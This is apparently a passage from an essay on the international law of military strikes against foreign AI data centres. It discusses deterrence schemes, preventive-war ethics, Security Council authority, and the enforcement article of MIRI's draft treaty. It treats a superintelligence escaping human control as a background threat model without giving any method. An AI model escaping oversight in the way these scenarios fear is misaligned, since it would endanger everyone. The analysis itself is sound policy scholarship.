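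One can recommend an exercise without recommending a strike. The players might well find that a strike would fail or do more harm than good, and it is better to learn this in an exercise than during a crisis. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, objected that it was reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers over what a data centre might one day do. This is a strong objection to striking, but a weaker one to studying in advance what a strike would involve.

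Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, took the proposal as a sign of how some American strategists think. He wrote that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States itself. He said he wanted to deter a war. Retaliation that broad would go well beyond what is needed to stop further strikes. Neither man speaks for his government, so neither has made a threat of force in the legal sense. But 蕃新聞 noted the odd contrast between the exchange and the first formal American–Chinese talks on AI safety, which the two governments were then preparing for mid-September.

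### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

While MAIM relies on threats to sabotage rivals' AI projects, Mueller asks how a state can dissuade others from attacking its own. He sorts the answers into three approaches.

A state can protect its projects by intercepting attacks, hiding or hardening its sites, and keeping spare capacity elsewhere. It pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can still target whatever is left exposed. Mueller adds that protection deters only if attacking is expensive. If a hacking attempt costs next to nothing, an attacker may as well try even when it expects to fail. Mueller also counts a first strike on the attacker's weapons as a form of protection, but warns that such a strike between the United States and China could set off a major war.

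A state can instead threaten to retaliate against an attacker. Threatening only the attacker's own AI projects may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its weaker programme to cripple a stronger one. Threats of heavier retaliation are less credible when the attack is small, and they do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. Mueller notes that a state could make such threats more credible by placing likely targets near civilians, so that any strike looks bound to escalate. For military data centres, this would conflict with the duty to keep military objectives away from civilians where feasible.

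The remaining approach is to reassure the rival enough that it would rather leave the project alone than attack it. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought their position would only get worse, and Mueller can imagine China's leaders feeling the same if they faced a decisive defeat over AGI. Shared research, open projects or a promise of lasting benefits could make defeat look less final. He does not expect quick results, because governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions. He also thinks China might prefer copying American advances to attacking.

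These approaches partly conflict. Kreps and colleagues use Mueller's chapter to show that a state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Some measures carry little risk of this conflict, such as adding spare capacity, improving tools for tracing cyberattacks, and boasting less about the military power that AGI will bring.

The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published through RAND in 2026, develops the protective approach by drawing on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops. In the rival case, this is more attractive than MAIM because it does not require threatening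 an unlawful attack and works even if A misjudges B's progress. But it depends on defences keeping pace, which anyone who expects one state to leap far ahead will doubt. It also offers little in the reckless case, since spare data centres do not protect a country from a system that nobody controls.

That case calls for restraint on both sides. Mazarr has argued that great-power rivalries are more stable when neither side threatens the other's survival. Applied to AI, this would mean that each government stops trying to be the only one with superintelligence and lets the other verify that it has stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will accept such checks unless deterrence pressures them to. They may be right about a government that thinks it can win safely, but one that fears losing control of its own system has a reason to accept checks anyway. Wildeford and Delaney observe that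 concessions made under threat can look to a domestic audience like yielding to blackmail, so an offer made before any ultimatum may be easier to accept.

Some ways of showing restraint prove much more than others. B can easily promise not to hand AI research over to machines, but the promise proves nothing. If B registers where its chips are and admits inspectors, A can at least compare the computing power in use with what B has declared. Bringing allies into the project may also help. Mueller suggests that even a group of countries without China could reassure Beijing if Beijing expected the allies to moderate American policy. Moving chips into buildings under joint supervision would prove the most, because B could not reverse it quickly. It would also leave B weaker if A broke the bargain, so the two would probably have to move their chips in stages, a few thousand at a time, each waiting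 for the other.

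## Who could authorise a strike, and should the right be widened?

Under present law, state A may bomb a data centre in state B only if B consents, if B's armed attack has begun or (on the wider view) is imminent, or if the Security Council authorises the bombing. A government that finds this too restrictive could press for a right of preventive self-defence that every state would hold, urge the Council to treat dangerous AI development as a threat to the peace, or seek a treaty whose members allow force against forbidden projects.

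### A right for every state

David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) reduces the argument for preventive war to two premises: a state's security is worth defending, and fighting now is better than fighting later. Luban, an American legal philosopher, accepts that both may be true in a particular case. But he judges a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time, and he thinks a rule based on these premises would permit far too many wars.

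Most of his reasons hold even if every government acts in good faith. No government can measure a distant threat accurately, and leaders rarely judge rationally when so much is at stake. Even the leaders of the threatening state may not know what they will want in a few years, and once the war has started nobody can find out whether the fear was justified. The rule would also make rivals such as India and Pakistan today, or the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, lawful targets of each other. If state A may attack based on an estimate that state B cannot predict, A becomes a danger to B, and B may then attack A under the same rule.

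If one state may bomb another's laboratories because the other might soon have a decisive AI system, its own laboratories may be bombed once it is in the same position. The leading developer would be the most exposed, since it would reach that position first. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, China would gain a right to bomb American data centres about six months before the United States gained the same right against China.

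Governments that want a wider right of self-defence seldom accept that their enemies have it too. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, quoted in the Mises Review, observed that the claims discussed as grounds for preventive war were also true of the United States, since the Bush administration was loudly threatening Iraq, Iran and North Korea. The administration would not have agreed that any of the three could therefore attack the United States in self-defence.

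Luban would allow a narrower right to strike "rogue" states, by which he means states with a militarist government, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on it and a growing capacity to threaten others. His model is Hitler's Germany in the mid-1930s. Only the threatened state could act, and only against a physical danger to its people. He excludes threats to prosperity because counting them would have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Under his rule, a state could not strike a rival only because it feared that the rival's AI would leave its economy behind.

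In the rival case, A could use this right if B met the description, though each might say the other did. The right doesn't cover the reckless case, because Luban requires the danger to come from the target's intentions. Otherwise, he argues, a state that chose to emit large amounts of greenhouse gas would be a lawful target. He is also wary of extending the right to cover states that negligently fail to control private groups, because that would have let the United States conquer Russia over its black market in uranium. The same worry applies to the private-developer case.

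Luban measures imminence by probability instead of time, and suggests 80 per cent as a possible threshold. But he warns against adding up small risks over many years. If a state has a 10 per cent chance of attacking in any one year, the chance of at least one attack passes 80 per cent after just over fifteen years, even though the state probably does not intend to attack now. This mistake is easy to make with AI forecasts because they often give the chance of an event by some future date, and a government can get a higher figure by choosing a later date.

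In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan considers what could justify killing people who have not attacked anyone. People who plan an unjust war may lose their right not to be attacked even before they start it. But a preventive war mostly kills soldiers who may know nothing of their leaders' plans. Killing them could be justified only if it prevented a much greater harm. Because their deaths are nearly certain and the future harm is speculative, he thinks that harm would have to be nearly apocalyptic.

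People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would say that this is such a harm. McMahan's reasoning makes a strike on an AI project easier to justify than most preventive wars, if A has strong evidence. An engineer who knowingly helps to build a system that may destroy other countries is also less innocent than a soldier asleep in barracks, though this is hardly true of the data centre's night guard. But a convincing moral case for one strike would not answer Luban, who objects to a rule that any frightened or dishonest government could use.

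### Whether clearer rules would help

Defenders of a wider right reply that a rule need not be so vague. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), Eric Posner and Alan Sykes modelled how states decide to use force against rogue states and argued that, under certain conditions, self-defence might properly extend to threats that are not yet imminent. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, the philosopher Randall Dipert holds that some preventive wars would meet any reasonable standard of evidence.

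Clarity could also prevent wars that nobody wants, so Yudkowsky wants governments to announce their threats in advance. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of his and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that even a leader who thought the danger was imaginary would hesitate to defy the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain together.

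A measurable limit, such as the amount of computation in a training run, would meet some of Luban's concerns. A would not have to guess what B's leaders intended, and B would know how to avoid an attack. But A would still have to find out how much computation B had used, which is difficult without inspectors. A precise rule, like a vague one, can also be used against those who wrote it. MIRI's draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, but DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that amount, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. If every state had been entitled to enforce that limit with bombs in 2025, China and the United States would have been lawful targets. States are unlikely to respect such a limit unless they have agreed to it.

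### What the Security Council could do

The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly. In 1992 its members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat. In 2014 the Council said the same of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, even though no government had intended it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said in 1995 that deciding whether a threat exists is largely political, although the Council must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter.

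On these precedents, the Council could act in all three AI cases. It could deal with a reckless science ministry without finding that the ministry was hostile or that an attack was near. The Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to have laws that stop private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. In the private-developer case, a similar resolution could oblige every state to license large training runs and shut down unlicensed ones. B would then have a definite legal duty, and A would no longer have to rely on the vague standard of due diligence.

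If B disobeyed, the Council could order it to admit inspectors, then impose sanctions, and finally authorise UN members to use "all necessary means", the phrase it used in 1990 before the war to free Kuwait. The Council has no army, so member states would carry out any strike. MIRI's draft cites several of the Council's measures against weapons programmes as precedents, including Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006. North Korea had already announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it was still a party to the UN Charter, which gave the Council its authority. The resolution did not permit force.

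Another of the draft's precedents, the bombing of Iraq by the United States and Britain in December 1998, is weaker. Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspectors, but the Council had not specifically authorised the campaign, so the two states relied on earlier resolutions. Russia and China condemned the bombing. States have also quarrelled over clear mandates. In 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and Russia and China later complained that NATO had used the mandate to help overthrow the government.

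A Security Council resolution authorising force over AI should name the sites that member states may attack and set an expiry date. Without an expiry date, the Council would need a new resolution to end the mandate, and a permanent member that wanted to keep bombing could veto that resolution.

The veto largely confines these powers to countries that are neither permanent members nor protected by one, so they cannot be used against the United States or China, the two leaders in frontier AI. This limit is partly deliberate. The political scientist Inis Claude compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, which cuts the Council off when the great powers are in sharp conflict. If the Council authorised the bombing of Chinese data centres against China's vote, it would be approving a war between nuclear powers. The veto keeps the Council out of such a war but leaves any danger from the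 data centres unaddressed.

When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can recommend collective action under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and its support would make a strike look less like one country's decision. But its recommendations do not bind states, and many lawyers doubt that the Assembly can make otherwise unlawful force lawful.

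### Answering for force before and after

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) proposes a way to make preventive force harder to abuse. A state that wanted to use it would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body review its conduct afterwards. The reviewers would judge whether the state had told the truth and used proportionate force, and would also judge the states that had opposed action. Whichever side had been wrong could face penalties.

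A powerful state could deposit money before the operation so that it could not later refuse to pay, as in the 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. To keep a permanent member from vetoing the review of its own war, Buchanan and Keohane adapt an idea from the lawyer Thomas Franck. The Council would agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, since the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The permanent members would have to cooperate, because in 1945 they claimed a veto over whether a question is procedural.

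The proposal encourages both sides to be careful with evidence. If A had to stake several billion dollars on its claim that B's model was about to escape, it would have a reason to check the claim. States opposing action would have to explain why they thought the risk was acceptable, which a state casting a veto does not have to do today.

With AI, the review would be harder than it was for Iraq, where inspectors could look for the weapons the Bush administration had described. After a raid on a data centre, reviewers could test any surviving copies of the model and search B's files for an order to attack, but B might refuse to let them in. Even with access, they could not learn what an unfinished system would have done. They could still ask whether A's evidence had been good enough when it acted, and whether A had reported it honestly. Penalties for wrongly blocking a strike would be less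 useful, because nobody would be left to impose them if the mistake led to human extinction.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, if the Council blocked action, the would-be attacker could take its case to a coalition of democratic states with its own procedures for accountability. This is the proposal's weakest part for AI. Buchanan and Keohane accept the usual view that current law forbids preventive force without the Council's authorisation, so the coalition could not legally authorise a strike unless the law changed. China would also see a coalition of democracies that approved strikes on Chinese laboratories as a hostile alliance, and could form its own coalition to approve strikes on American laboratories. Each side would then have approval to strike the other, which is the symmetry Luban fears, but with more states involved.

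### The draft treaty's Article XII

MIRI's draft would create a coalition under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Article XII sets out the "Protective Actions" that any member could take to stop the development of superintelligence. It declares that such development anywhere would threaten every member, and invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which it says "may require pre-emptive actions". Members can record how they read Article 51, but they cannot change its meaning for the rest of the UN.

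A member could act when it had "credible evidence" that any state or other actor was working on superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or imminently intended to. The imminent event here is the start of the forbidden work, rather than an attack as in the law of self-defence. Credible evidence is also a weaker standard than the "clear and convincing" evidence lawyers often ask for.

Another article makes the trigger easier to meet. Members would presume that unauthorised development beyond the limits on training was aimed at superintelligence, so A would not have to prove B's purpose. The presumption arguably covers even an unreported run of just over 10²² operations, since runs of that size need approval. Anyone could keep up to sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. At half their maximum speed, those chips would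 reach 10²² operations in about fifteen days and 10²⁴, where training is banned, in about four years. Bombing a company for a fortnight's unreported training would be grossly disproportionate, but the company might still have to prove that it was not trying to build superintelligence.

The draft calls force a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", a member would first try measures such as restrictions on trade or assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It would not need the Council's agreement to use force. Almost any training run can look urgent to a government that fears it, so members could invoke the exception in most cases.

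The draft permits actions including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware, provided they are necessary and proportionate. Members would limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Humanitarian law is stricter, because it forbids an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm even if the mission requires it. But the draft also rules out conquest, regime change and the seizure of resources, which would remove some of the most common pretexts for war.

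A member that took action would, as soon as security permitted, publicly explain its purpose, identify the targets and promise to stop once stated conditions were met. This is among the draft's best ideas, because B would know how to end the attack, which it could not learn from secret sabotage. The member would still have to report immediately to the Security Council, as Article 51 requires.

The action would end when the coalition certified that the forbidden work had stopped, when B verifiably gave up or destroyed its equipment, or when the attacker decided that the danger had passed. But each member of the Executive Council could veto decisions of the coalition's technical body, and the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a certificate that would end its own action.

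Other members would promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation, call it aggression or take reprisals. The Executive Council would then review whether the action had been necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it found fault, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend further Protective Actions. *Article XII*, the version on the book's website, also requires the Council to report to a conference of all the parties. Because the Council needs consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, but a smaller member could not.

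MIRI argues that all this should be spelled out because deterrence is central to the treaty and written conditions can limit abuse. The conditions are much better than none. But any member could strike on its own evidence, without a prior vote, and the treaty's two most powerful members could stop anyone from condemning them.

### What a treaty can and cannot permit

Under an old rule, included in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not agreed to it, so most of Article XII does not apply to non-members. If B has never joined, it breaks no duty to A by exceeding the treaty's limits, and it has not promised to refrain from retaliation. The coalition could not bind B by threatening to bomb it until it signed, because under the same convention a treaty is void if a state joins it under an unlawful threat of force.

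The draft would also let members take Protective Actions against a state that had left. To leave, a state would have to give twelve months' notice and remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable under supervision. A state can accept duties that outlast its membership, but it is doubtful that it can permanently give up the right to object to other states bombing its territory.

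Even among members, Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter duties priority over duties under any other treaty. If Article XII allowed an attack that Article 2(4) forbids, the Charter would prevail. The clause that Protective Actions are not aggression would not by itself make such an attack lawful, since states cannot exempt an act from the ban by renaming it.

The ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, which creates a greater danger for the draft. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it is entirely void, and they cannot save the rest by removing the conflicting part. If a court found that Article XII authorised aggression against non-members, the draft's training limits and inspections could also be void. A court would probably try to avoid that result by reading "self-defence" in Article XII as allowing only what the Charter allows,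 but the clause would then add little to existing law.

MIRI's best legal argument is consent. A government can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, so it may also be able to agree in advance that they can enter if it starts a forbidden project. African Union members gave this kind of advance consent in 2000, when they adopted Article 4(h) of the Union's Constitutive Act. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane later considered similar commitments as a supplement to the Security Council.

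Article 4(h) differs from Article XII in that it applies only to members, requires a decision by the Union's Assembly of heads of state, and covers only crimes that international law already defines. The Assembly decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority, so no country can act alone or veto an intervention. Lawyers disagree about whether the Union also needs the Security Council's authorisation, which Article 53 of the UN Charter requires for enforcement by regional organisations. The Union has never used the power. It came closest in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council proposed sending 5,000 troops to Burundi against the government's wishes, but the Assembly declined the following month.

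An AI treaty on the African model would let its members vote to disable a named data centre in a member state after inspectors had confirmed a breach. This would have a much firmer legal basis than the present Article XII, though it would be hard to say whether a strike was still lawful if the member withdrew its consent just beforehand. Force against non-members would require Security Council authorisation or a genuine case of self-defence.

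This would leave the coalition with less freedom to act against a country like North Korea. But a treaty led by the United States and China would already have the support of the two governments whose vetoes matter most for AI. If Russia and Britain also joined, as the book's website imagines, France would be the only permanent member outside the treaty that could veto a strike. The political agreement needed for MIRI's treaty would therefore also make the Security Council much more useful, and treaty members would have less need for a licence to act alone. Delay would still be a problem, but the Council could reduce it by approving an emergency procedure in advance.

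### What governments are discussing

Governments are discussing much milder measures. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
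- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is close to the danger in the reckless case. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told him current safety methods have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Yet the British announcement does not mention force, sanctions or any other penalty for a country that refuses to cooperate. The scientific panel and regular dialogue that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 cover only non-military AI and have no enforcement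 powers.

G20 declarations are normally political promises. If the compact takes that form, breaking it would not in itself be unlawful, so other states could respond with retorsion but not countermeasures. The compact could still affect the law indirectly. If the world's largest economies agreed that developers should report incidents and admit independent experts, a government that required neither would find it harder to claim that it had taken reasonable care. The reports could also show whether a feared project was dangerous, which A would otherwise have to learn from spies.

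Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. They may find it easier to accept a compact that does not authorise force, since neither would be agreeing to let anyone bomb its data centres.
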